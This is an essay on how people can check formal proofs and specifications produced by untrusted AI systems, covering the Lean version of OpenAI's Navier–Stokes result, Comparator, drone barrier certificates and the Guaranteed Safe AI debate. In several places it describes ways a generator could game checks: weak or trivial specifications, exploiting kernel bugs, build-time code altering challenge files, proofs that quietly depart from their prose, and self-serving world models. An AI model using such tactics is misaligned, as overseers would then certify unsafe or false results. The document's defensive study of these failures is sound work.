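Huang and colleagues describe Clover, a system from 2023, which instead has a model generate code, formal annotations and an English description, then checks that the three are consistent. This can catch an error in one of them. But if the English description is "returns a number that is not negative", the postcondition is that the result is at least 0, and the program returns 0, all three are consistent even though none of them is about the maximum. The check is more useful if the overseer writes the English description. A verifier can't compare English with a formula, though, so a person or another model has to judge whether they match.

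To filter their data, Yang and colleagues asked a model whether each program's specification made the task trivial. They asked five times with slightly different wording and took the majority answer. If each answer had an independent 10 per cent chance of missing such a specification, the majority would miss fewer than 1 in 100. But the answers probably aren't independent, because a model that gets a definition wrong may well give the same wrong answer all five times. If the errors always coincided, the majority would miss 10 in 100.

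Bursuc and colleagues also had a model compare each translated specification with its original. This caught some attempts to make a task trivial, such as replacing a complicated postcondition with "true". But the poor translations they later found by hand were in tasks that had passed their quality checks. According to Vempaty and colleagues, a system called AxDafny uses both a model that looks for cheating and simple searches for missing postconditions, trivial postconditions and commands that skip the proof. The searches don't depend on the model's judgement, so they should catch blatant cases that it misses. Catching a weak definition like MaxCorrect would still depend on the model.

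### Can an overseer judge a specification she could not have written?

A reviewer can sometimes recognise a weakness she missed in a specification, because a short example is often enough to show it. Suppose the generator sends a sorting program with the postcondition that each number in the output is at most as large as the next one. A busy reviewer might accept this. But if somebody points out that it allows the program to return an empty list when given [2, 1], she can see at once that the specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

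A witness can also expose subtler faults. Suppose the postcondition for the maximum program requires the result to be in the list and at least as large as the numbers in positions 1 to n − 1, where n is the length of the list. Dafny counts positions from 0, so this leaves out the first number. For [7, 3, 5], the specification accepts 5. Many reviewers would miss the error in the formula, but anyone could see that 5 is not the largest of those three numbers.

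The overseer can therefore have another AI system look for pairs of inputs and outputs that the specification accepts but she would not. Software can confirm that the specification accepts each pair, so she only has to judge whether the output is wrong. Failing to find such a pair doesn't show that none exist.

The overseer also has to recognise wrong outputs. If the program calculates drug doses from a patient's weight and kidney function, and the specification allows 40 milligrams for a particular patient, an overseer who doesn't know pharmacology can't tell whether this is a mistake. She would have to ask someone who does, or find a published table of doses.

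Bursuc and colleagues' inspection shows that people can find weak specifications by reading them, but the readers were researchers in the field, and most of the tasks have solutions of under 100 lines. Specifications for real software are harder to inspect. Ma and colleagues report that the median specification is 16 lines long in DafnyBench and 117 lines long in SWE-Proof, and that SWE-Proof's specifications use terms specific to each project. It isn't clear how well someone who couldn't write such a specification could find a gap in one.

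The overseer may not have to read every specification. In a large verified program, each function has its own specification, which the verifier uses when it checks the function's callers. If the generator makes an inner function's postcondition too weak, Dafny may be unable to verify the functions that call it, as Huang and colleagues point out. If the postcondition is too strong, Dafny can't verify the inner function itself. Inner specifications are therefore as harmless as loop invariants, provided that Dafny verifies every function without unproved assumptions. The overseer can concentrate on the specifications of functions that she or other people will call directly. But she has to read the definition of every term in those specifications, since a weak definition like MaxCorrect may be in another file.

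She can also write down the part of the specification that she understands. Suppose a generator writes a file-compression program with a hundred-line specification that she can't follow. She knows that compressing a file and then decompressing it should return the original. She can state this in one line and ask the verifier to prove that the long specification implies it for every file. Yan and colleagues' two statements do this if her specification replaces the reference. Necula and Lee proposed the same arrangement for safety policies that come from an untrusted programmer.

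If the proof succeeds, she can rely on her one line without trusting the other hundred. But the proof guarantees only what she wrote, and a program that leaves every file unchanged would satisfy her line without compressing anything. To rule that out, she would have to add a requirement about the size of the compressed file. She can't require every compressed file to be smaller than the original, because no program can do that and still recover every file. There are fewer short files than long ones, so two different files would compress to the same file. She would have to say which files should shrink and by how much, which requires knowing something about compression.

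## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal AI system had solved it. The company published a paper in ordinary mathematical prose and a Lean version. The system couldn't choose the problem, because Charles Fefferman of Princeton had stated it a quarter of a century earlier. But an AI model wrote the Lean version, so a reader has to check that the theorem in Lean is the one Fefferman stated.

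### What OpenAI claims to have proved

For a fluid that doesn't compress, the equations are:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν Δu − ∇p + f  and  ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each place and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction), and f is an outside force, such as stirring. The first equation is Newton's second law. The second equation requires that fluid never piles up or thins out. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth, with no jumps or corners, always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

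Fefferman's description requires a proof of any one of four statements. Under A and B, a smooth flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Under C and D, there is some smooth starting flow and some smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts forever. A and C are about infinite space, while B and D are about a space that repeats in every direction. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository with the Lean version, lists proofs of both C and D for every positive viscosity. For C, the theorem excludes only solutions whose kinetic energy stays bounded, which matches Fefferman's description.

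In OpenAI's example, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. It forms a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up, while its total energy stays finite.

The problem would be easy if the force didn't have to be smooth. We can rearrange the first equation to find a force that produces almost any flow, including one that blows up, but the force will usually blow up too. To avoid this, the large terms in the equation have to cancel. A much simpler equation shows how they can: u′ = u² + f, where u is a single number that changes with time. If u = 1/(1 − t), then u goes to infinity as t approaches 1. But u′ and u² are both 1/(1 − t)², so f is 0 throughout.

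Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits much of the strategy to the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had produced blow-ups by combining infinitely many layers, each with a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth. OpenAI's system found a way to keep the combined force smooth.

OpenAI gave different groups of AI agents different versions of the problem. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

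Statement C allows an outside force and statement A doesn't, so proving C doesn't rule out A. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming a blow-up with no outside force, which would make A false. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked the claim. The proof also depends on a numerical certificate that the team had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

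OpenAI's own result had more support by then, but mostly because of its Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that in early November mathematicians were still trying to follow the prose proof.

### What a reader has to inspect

A reader who wants to know only whether the theorem is true can ignore most of the Lean code. She needs to check the statement of the final theorem, the definitions it uses, the axioms the proof relies on, and whether Lean's kernel accepts the proof. Software can do the last two checks, but someone who understands the original problem has to check the statement and its definitions.

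A small omission in the statement could make the theorem trivial:

| What the Lean statement might leave out | How to "prove" a breakdown |
|---|---|
| The starting flow must not compress or expand the fluid | Start with fluid rushing outwards from a point. No incompressible flow can begin like that, so no solution exists. |
| The force must be smooth | Switch the force on suddenly. Smooth flows and pressures require a smooth force, so no smooth solution exists. |
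| Solutions may have varying pressure | Start with an ordinary vortex. It needs lower pressure at its centre to keep the fluid circling, so no solution exists. |

The last row shows that the definition of a solution matters as much as the theorem's wording. OpenAI's theorem is that no solution exists, so an overly narrow definition of "solution" would make it easier to prove. An overly broad definition would do the same for statement A, which is that a solution always exists.

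Lean's conventions can also mislead a reader, because Lean assigns a value to some expressions that mathematicians consider undefined. For example, 1/0 and the derivative of a function at a corner are both 0 in Lean. A statement about derivatives therefore has to require separately that the functions are smooth.

Lean users have worried about such mistakes before. In January 2026, people on the Lean Zulip forum (2026) discussed a claim about the Navier–Stokes problem that relied on a formal statement from a public collection. Tomas Skrivan remembered the collection as mostly AI-generated, with many issues.

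Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. The first says that logically equivalent statements are equal, the second says that related objects become equal when we group them into classes, and the third is the axiom of choice. If the proof uses any others, the reader needs to know why. The reader also relies on Lean's kernel, in which the developers had fixed several bugs that summer. One commenter on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, thought that such bugs appear only in deliberately constructed examples, and that a misstated problem was the likelier danger. Another replied that an unchecked swarm of AI agents might well find a bug and exploit it.

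### Comparator

A reader can avoid relying on OpenAI's statement by writing her own and using Comparator, the tool in Lean's strictest checking procedure. Lean's *Comparator* explains how it works. The overseer writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem with "sorry" in place of the proof. The generator supplies a solution file, which contains the same theorem with a real proof. Comparator then does the following:

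1. It builds each file in a sandbox, which prevents the code from altering the rest of the computer, and exports the results.
2. It checks that the theorem is the same in both files, including every definition on which the statement depends.
3. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms that the overseer has permitted.
4. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel, and through the independent kernel nanoda if the overseer asks for it.

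If the generator's file defined "smooth force" loosely enough to allow a sudden jump, its theorem might look identical to the overseer's. Comparator would still find the different definition in step 2 and reject the solution.

This works only if the overseer can trust the challenge file and everything it imports. One user on Lean Zulip argued for challenge files that import only Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, because they give both sides a clear target. The overseer also must not have compiled the solution beforehand, since malicious code could have altered her challenge file during the build.

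OpenAI's repository gives the commands for an ordinary build, then refers readers to separate instructions for checking the proofs with Comparator. A distrustful reader should skip the ordinary build or run it on another computer. If she uses a challenge file from OpenAI, she has to read it as carefully as she would the original theorem.

Comparator can also check challenges in which the generator fills in part of the statement, but these are easy to game. Suppose the overseer wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is true. She asks for a statement X and a proof that the hypothesis is true exactly when X is true, hoping that X will be "true" or "false". The generator can choose the Riemann hypothesis itself as X, which makes the proof trivial. The kernel accepts it, but the overseer learns nothing. Lean's developers therefore want someone or something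 else to check every such answer.

### The prose and the Lean proof differ

A Lean proof of the final theorem doesn't show that the prose proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a simple example using the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra this argument: p(x) equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², and neither factor is negative, so p(x) isn't either.

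The theorem is true, but the argument is wrong because it factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1. Bastounis and colleagues asked the model to write the argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof using the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the supposed translation might think the original argument was sound.

This can easily happen when an AI system revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. The kernel checks whether the code proves the theorem, not whether the code follows the prose proof. If the prose proof contains an error, the system has to depart from it to get its code accepted.

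Bastounis and colleagues found differences of this kind in OpenAI's work. Lemma 8.6 in OpenAI's paper is about the equation Nφ = F on a torus, a square with opposite edges joined. F is a known smooth function, N measures how fast a function changes in one fixed direction, and φ is the unknown. The paper bounds the derivatives of φ up to order m using those of F up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem requires derivatives of F up to order m + 5, so it assumes more to reach a similar conclusion.

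Both numbers come from writing F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k, where a larger k means a finer ripple:

- If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave for k has a size of at most about 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴.
- Solving for φ can multiply this by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by about |k|ᵐ. This leaves about 1/|k|³.
- The number of pairs at a distance of about r from the origin grows in proportion to r. Together, those waves contribute about r × 1/r³, or 1/r², and adding up 1/r² for every r gives a finite total.

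The Lean proof uses waves that shrink like 1/|k|⁴, so it needs one more derivative of F than the paper's bound does. The Lean theorem therefore doesn't establish the bound with m + 4 derivatives. This doesn't suggest that the paper's bound is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether the prose proof is correct.

Their other main example is inequality 10.19, which the paper uses to show that two solutions of the constructed problem must have the same velocity. Let w be the difference between the two velocities. The paper's bound depends on the size of w within a large region. The Lean version's bound also depends on how sharply w varies there, and neither bound is clearly better. The paper's proof cites a published theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact about the same operator and a different series of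 inequalities. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment rather than at "almost every" moment, as in the paper.

GPT-6 Astra described each of these discrepancies in a little over three minutes, after Bastounis and colleagues told it which passage worried them. Confirming the discrepancies by hand took much longer.

The differences don't threaten the final theorem. The Lean lemmas are intermediate predicates, like a loop invariant from an untrusted programmer. If a later step had needed the bound with m + 4 derivatives, Lean would have rejected that step. Anders Hansen, one of the three critics, thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has checked only one, and people have to referee the other in the usual way before trusting it.

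An overseer could narrow the gap by writing a separate challenge for each important lemma in the prose. Comparator accepts a list of theorems, so one could be Lemma 8.6 with exactly m + 4 derivatives. In the polynomial example, she would ask for a proof that p(x) equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² for every x, and no generator could supply one. Proofs that met these challenges would certify the lemmas as the prose states them, though the prose might still give a bad reason for a true lemma.

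An AI system could also write the prose from the finished Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody would then have to check the translation from Lean to prose.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate prose into Lean with complete reliability. They claim that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem.

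They imagine a textbook that gives a polynomial p and defines n as the smallest whole number for which p(n, x₁, x₂, …) = 0 has no solution in whole numbers x₁, x₂, … (counting from 0). The textbook then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark makes sense only if such an n exists, even though it looks trivial.

If p = x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n, so no n qualifies and r is undefined. Lean still accepts a translation, because a natural way to write "the smallest number such that" in Lean returns 0, without an error, when no number qualifies. This makes n = 0 and r = 1, and the remark becomes 4 = 4.

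To avoid this, a translator must determine whether n exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide this for every polynomial with nine or more of the variables x₁, x₂ and so on, even with access to a device that solves the halting problem. They construct still harder questions by adding more alternations of "there is" and "for all" to the definition of n. Their claim about "any computational problem" refers to this series of questions. It applies to a translator that must always either translate faithfully or correctly report that no faithful translation is possible.

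The proof doesn't show that any particular text is hard to translate. With the polynomial x₁ + x₂ + 1 − n instead, the left-hand side is at least 1 when n is 0, so there is no solution and the smallest qualifying n is 0. A translator could include this one-line argument and use the definition safely. If it refused every definition that came without such an argument, it would never make this mistake, but it would refuse some legitimate texts. The overseer would again have soundness without completeness. Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy translator would often have to admit that it didn't know.

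The example also mixes translation with proof. We can translate "7 is even" into Lean faithfully without being able to prove it. Similarly, a translator could write "there is a smallest such n" as a claim and leave it unproved. The textbook example is so hard because Bastounis and colleagues want code that Lean accepts in full, which requires the translator to find out whether the textbook is right.

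None of this makes Lemma 8.6 difficult to translate. Bastounis and colleagues wrote the bound from OpenAI's paper beside the Lean bound in the same notation, and the difference is obvious. Their evidence about OpenAI's paper does not depend on the theorem about translators.

Nobody has a checker for faithfulness. In the spring of 2026, Meta said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. It had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the translations themselves. Jack McCarthy looked at one book, for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56 per cent of the target statements, and couldn't find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that, in the algebraic geometry folder, the project had proved the results that were already in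 Mathlib and failed on everything else.

The Clay problem is easier to check than a textbook because its statement is short and many experts know it well. Any definition or theorem in a textbook could be misstated in Lean, which would lead to a proof of the wrong thing, and a mistake in an early definition affects everything that depends on it.

### Accepting a theorem without understanding it

Many mathematicians accept OpenAI's theorem but complain that they have learned little from it. Hindustan Times reported that at a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October, many of them criticised AI companies for releasing barely readable papers and keeping the details of other results secret. Bastounis and colleagues quote a declaration, initiated by 25 Fields Medal winners, which calls solving problems only a proxy for understanding. They add that mathematicians care about the Riemann hypothesis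 partly because a proof might contain ideas that are useful elsewhere, and that few people would read millions of lines of Lean to find them.

Quanta Magazine quotes Buckmaster calling the first proof that a language model produced for his project with Alpöge "the most horrendous I have ever read". In September the two released three papers early, after word of their work had reached OpenAI, and Buckmaster apologised that one was "AI slop". The blog Computational Complexity describes Lean as a kind of time-stamp that lets people claim a theorem before they have written a proper explanation. In the comments, one reader asked whether Grigori Perelman had advanced science or merely solved a problem when he proved the Poincaré conjecture, the first of the seven Clay problems to be solved. Another replied that Perelman's techniques had since found other uses.

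A certificate shows only that the theorem is true, so it can't settle this complaint, but it may still help people find an explanation. Researchers now know that a smooth force can produce a blow-up, so they don't need to spend years trying to prove the opposite. They can also study OpenAI's paper knowing that its conclusion is correct, even if some of its steps turn out to be wrong.

Some overseers have begun to accept results on this basis. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the first part of another Clay problem, about the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. OpenAI had convened a committee of five outside physicists, who checked that the Lean version corresponded to the problem and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that the Lean version has about a million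 lines and that the committee members "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page prose proof. At that point OpenAI hadn't released the prose proof, so other mathematicians couldn't compare it with the Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues had done for Navier–Stokes.

Someone who announces a proof may be in the same position as the committee. On the day Alpöge and Buckmaster posted their Navier–Stokes paper, Alpöge also announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense. Hindustan Times reported that James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was nevertheless 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct.

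Most AI-written mathematics gets far less attention than the Navier–Stokes proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the model that produced that proof. Only some have Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. A referee has to follow the prose if there is no Lean version. Even when there is one, somebody has to compare the formal statement with the claim in the manuscript. Plenty of experts will do that for a famous problem, but it may be hard to find even one for a minor result.

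## Safety certificates for machines in the physical world

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem is about equations, and it would be true even if no real fluid obeyed them. A safety certificate for a drone or a power grid also proves something about equations, but it protects people only if those equations describe the real machine and its surroundings. That description, or model, is therefore part of the trusted base.

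### A drone between two walls

Suppose a drone flies down a corridor with a wall 4 metres away on either side of its planned path. Let x be its distance from the path in metres, positive to the right and negative to the left. Each second, the controller halves x, and then the wind pushes the drone by a distance d of up to 1 metre either way:

next x = 0.5x + d, with |d| ≤ 1.

The drone starts within 1 metre of the path, so |x| ≤ 1. Any state with |x| ≥ 4 is unsafe.

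A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state and passes three tests:

1. **Start.** B is at most 0 in every starting state.
2. **Unsafe.** B is positive in every unsafe state.
3. **Step.** If B is at most 0 now, it is at most 0 one step later, whatever the wind does.

A machine that starts with B at or below 0 therefore stays there and never reaches an unsafe state. The condition "B is at most 0" works like a loop invariant, and the overseer can accept it from an untrusted generator for the same reason.

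Here the generator can supply B(x) = |x| − 2. At the start |x| is at most 1, so B is at most −1. In an unsafe state |x| is at least 4, so B is at least 2. For the step test, suppose |x| is at most 2. Halving it leaves at most 1, and the wind adds at most 1, so |x| is still at most 2.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) note in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* that every safe machine has such a function. Setting B to 0 in every state the machine can reach and to 1 everywhere else gives one. But to write that function down, the generator would have to know which states the machine can reach, which is what the overseer wanted to find out.

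### When the wind is stronger than the model

Suppose real gusts push the drone by up to 3 metres. From x = 1, the drone can go to 0.5 + 3 = 3.5, and a second later to 1.75 + 3 = 4.75, which is past the wall. The certificate still passes all three tests, because the checker uses the model, in which no gust exceeds 1 metre. Running the checker again, or using a different one, wouldn't reveal the problem.

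The results change if the overseer puts stronger gusts into the model. The table compares B(x) = |x| − 2 with B(x) = |x| − 3, which keeps the drone within 3 metres of its path.

| Largest gust in the model | 2-metre certificate | 3-metre certificate | Can the drone hit a wall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | passes | passes | no |
| 1.5 metres | fails | passes | no |
| 1.8 metres | fails | fails | no |
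| 3 metres | fails | fails | yes |

An overseer who isn't sure about the wind can ask for the 3-metre certificate, which remains valid for gusts of up to 1.5 metres. With gusts of 1.8 metres, both certificates fail, even though the drone never gets further than 3.6 metres from the path and is therefore safe. With gusts of 3 metres, no certificate can pass.

### Certificates from neural networks

A person can find a certificate as simple as |x| − 2 without a neural network, but a power grid may have thousands of variables. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Nora Ammann calls neural certificates promising for such systems because checking one is far easier than finding it.

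*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual method. Researchers train a network on sample states until it seems to pass the three tests, then use a solver to verify it, because a network can pass at a million sample points and fail between them. If the check fails, they train again. For the drone, training might first produce |x| − 1.5. This passes the start and unsafe tests, but the solver could find that from x = 1.5 a gust of 1 metre takes the drone to 1.75, where B is positive. The researchers can add that state to the samples before they retrain the network.

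Many of these networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Two are enough for the drone, since |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each unit is either on or off, and for any fixed combination of on and off units the network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. But a hundred units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, though many may never occur. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for such a certificate to be valid, and an algorithm that can either verify the certificate or show that it is wrong.

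The set-based method instead builds the check into the training by calculating with whole regions of states at once. For example, if x is anywhere from 1 to 2 and d is anywhere from −1 to 1, the next x is between −0.5 and 2, so |x| − 2 is at most 0 throughout. The calculated regions may be too large, which can make the method reject a valid certificate, but it never accepts an invalid one. When the training error reaches zero, the certificate is valid for the model. The amount of computation grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem. An overseer who didn't run the training would still want to repeat the final calculation.

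Other methods divide the states into a grid. With ten intervals for each variable, three variables give 1,000 cells and a hundred variables give 10¹⁰⁰. Alavi and colleagues avoid this growth for monotone systems, in which raising any variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. Their method also requires every state higher than an unsafe state to be unsafe. In a traffic network, this would mean that adding cars to a dangerously full road never makes it safe.

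For example, suppose the drone has a wall only on its right, so B(x) = x − 2 is sufficient. The overseer runs a simulator once, with x = 2 and the strongest gust to the right, d = 1, and the next x is 2. Any smaller x or d would give a smaller result, so this single run covers every state with B at most 0 and every gust.

With this approach, Alavi and colleagues certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables and a traffic network with 1,000. Under some assumptions about how they divide up the states, the number of simulator runs grows only in proportion to the number of variables. They don't need the system's equations, but they do need to know that the system is monotone, which they suggest inferring from physical laws or the system's structure. Some systems aren't monotone. For example, more foxes this year can mean fewer rabbits next year. Alavi and colleagues point out that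 any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. In either case, the certificate is about the simulator, so if the simulator doesn't model 3-metre gusts, even a hundred thousand runs won't include one.

### Proofs from systems smarter than people

Some researchers want to use certificates to control AI systems far more capable than any drone. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people can rely on proofs from systems smarter than themselves, because even a superintelligent system can't prove a falsehood, and checking a proof takes little computation. One checker for the Metamath proof system is only 300 lines long. An overseer can therefore use a proof without knowing whether the AI that found it shares her goals.

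One proposal would extend proof-carrying code from Necula and Lee's packet filters to most kinds of dangerous technology. AI systems would write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker. People would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI. Tamper-resistant hardware would not operate without a proof. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, the design software, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones meant to spread it would each require a proof of safety, and any of them could stop the attack.

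Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the deployed systems to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful knowledge, and other AI tools would then convert it into ordinary code. They acknowledge that a system able to turn all its own knowledge into code might need to be as capable as the systems they want to control.

The 2026 bugs in Lean's kernel show that a real checker can accept a false proof. The larger difficulty is with the argument in "Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" that proof is the only safe path. The paper cites Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. It concludes that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful adversary may find it.

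The theorem guarantees only that the violation happens in some world that the axioms allow, which may not be ours. If the overseer's axioms put no limit on the wind, she can't prove the drone safe, even if real gusts never exceed 1 metre. She can add that limit as an axiom and get her proof, but the proof then applies to the real drone only if the limit is correct.

### World model, specification and verifier

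The following year, Tegmark and Omohundro joined a larger group that gave this problem more attention. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance. OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for months, they write, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. They propose systems with three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
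- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

For the drone, the three parts are the equation with its wind limit, the requirement to stay less than 4 metres from the path, and the software that runs the three tests. None of them depends on how the AI works. If an AI chose a correction u each second, so that next x = x + u + d, the verifier could allow only corrections that bring x + u to within 1 metre of the path. The wind could then push the drone no further than 2 metres from the path, and nobody would need to understand why the AI chose one permitted correction over another.

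Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The drone examples here are only illustrations.

| Level | World model | Example for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | An AI that learned from recorded flights |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A neural network that predicts the next position |
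| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against some that people wrote | AI-written wind models, tested against known ones |
| 3 | Causal models that experts fully audit | Equations that engineers have read line by line |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they follow soundly from the laws of physics | A wind limit derived from fluid dynamics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | "The software never orders more than full power" |

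They rank specifications similarly, from the intuitions of human judges to a formula for everything people might want in every situation. Most of their practical examples, such as avoiding collisions, are in between.

A world model can also include the chance that it is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps guarantees a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the machine stays safe. Suppose the chance of a gust exceeding the drone's limit is 1 in 1,000 each second. After 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, the proof guarantees only a 37 per cent chance of safety. The real figure is probably higher, since one strong gust won't always cause a crash. But it could be lower if an AI steers towards situations where the model is wrong, because an ε estimated from ordinary flights wouldn't apply there.

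### What nobody can model

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the world is too complicated for proofs about the most serious threats. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Verification protected the mission against some bugs, but not against a defective transistor or a bad landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 per cent to about 40 per cent.

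Biology is much harder. Dickson describes a 2022 simulation, among the most advanced of its time, that covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. He argues that to predict exactly what a new virus would do to a person, we would have to simulate some 36 trillion human cells for years. We would also need to know their initial state. In 2024, Google researchers finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

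Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be inexact as long as it is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen, and perhaps more. The drone's model doesn't predict individual gusts, but the certificate is valid as long as every gust is within the limit.

Her answer about viruses uses the same idea. A virus has to enter a cell to infect it, so a checker could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect people. The checker would also reject some useful gene therapies, a tradeoff she accepts. But it would cover only one route to harm, and Dickson mentions another, inserting the DNA directly into a human cell. The biology may also be too hard. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compared one proposal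 that relied on modelling biology to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

A commenter under Dickson's essay thinks he chose an unnecessarily hard target, since a DNA synthesis machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens would already be useful. Such a proof requires only a list of forbidden sequences, not a model of the human body. But an AI could design a new pathogen that avoids everything on the list.

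Human behaviour is another problem. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving that the system is safe for all of them. A self-driving car's model could assume that a pedestrian may run in any direction, faster than any sprinter. That covers everybody, but the car could never pass somebody on a pavement at normal speed, because under the model's assumptions she might jump in front of it. If we narrow the set so that the car can drive, somebody may behave in a way that the set excludes.

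With conversation, it's hard to say what the set should contain. A commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. If the model allows a person to do anything after reading a message, no message is provably safe. Ammann doesn't claim to solve this in her essay. She considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, but recommends it for areas that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

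She also excludes AI systems that can discover and exploit new physical principles. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues think current physics is accurate enough in many settings, as long as the specification also keeps the system within those settings.

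Dickson's complaint that nobody can guarantee a failure rate of zero is weaker because the specification can instead set an acceptable probability of harm, as Agustín Martínez Suñé pointed out in reply.

### Monitors and backups

Engineers can watch for signs that a model is wrong. After the first strong gust, the drone's computer detects that x has risen from 1 to 3.5, although the model allows at most 1.5. It can then switch to a backup controller. Suppose the backup uses much more power and cancels the whole drift each second, so that next x = d. Even with gusts of 3 metres, the drone then stays within 3 metres of the path.

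With such a backup, the overseer needs to prove less about the AI in control. Ammann describes a design in which the AI only has to keep the machine in states from which the backup can recover, so each proof may need to cover only the next few steps.

One critic of her essay called the idea of useful, sound approximations "risible", and argued that monitoring would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. But the guarantee depends on the model, and the monitor checks whether the model still fits. Monitoring doesn't always help. If the first gust pushed the drone 5 metres, the drone would hit the wall before its computer detected anything. An AI that wanted to cause harm would presumably look for such failures.

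The overseer also has to know that the certificate is about the machine in front of her. Dickson points out that a synthesis machine may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor that its proof doesn't cover, and that users can't inspect an online chatbot at all. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods for linking a proof to a particular system, but agrees that people would still have to trust the hardware.

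### Who writes the world model?

Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI will do most of the proving, but Dickson replies that modelling is the harder part, and that AI may not help enough with it until AI is already dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write world models as programs that people can read. This could save a lot of work, but an untrusted AI could choose assumptions that make it look safe. It could write a wind limit of 1 metre when the true limit is 3, just as a generator that writes its own program specification can choose a weak one.

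The overseer can compare the model with measurements, but these may miss rare events. If a 3-metre gust comes at random about once a day, three hours of recordings have about an 88 per cent chance of containing none. Ammann therefore wants human experts to write the model and remain able to audit all of it, while narrow AI tools suggest parts and find surprising consequences.

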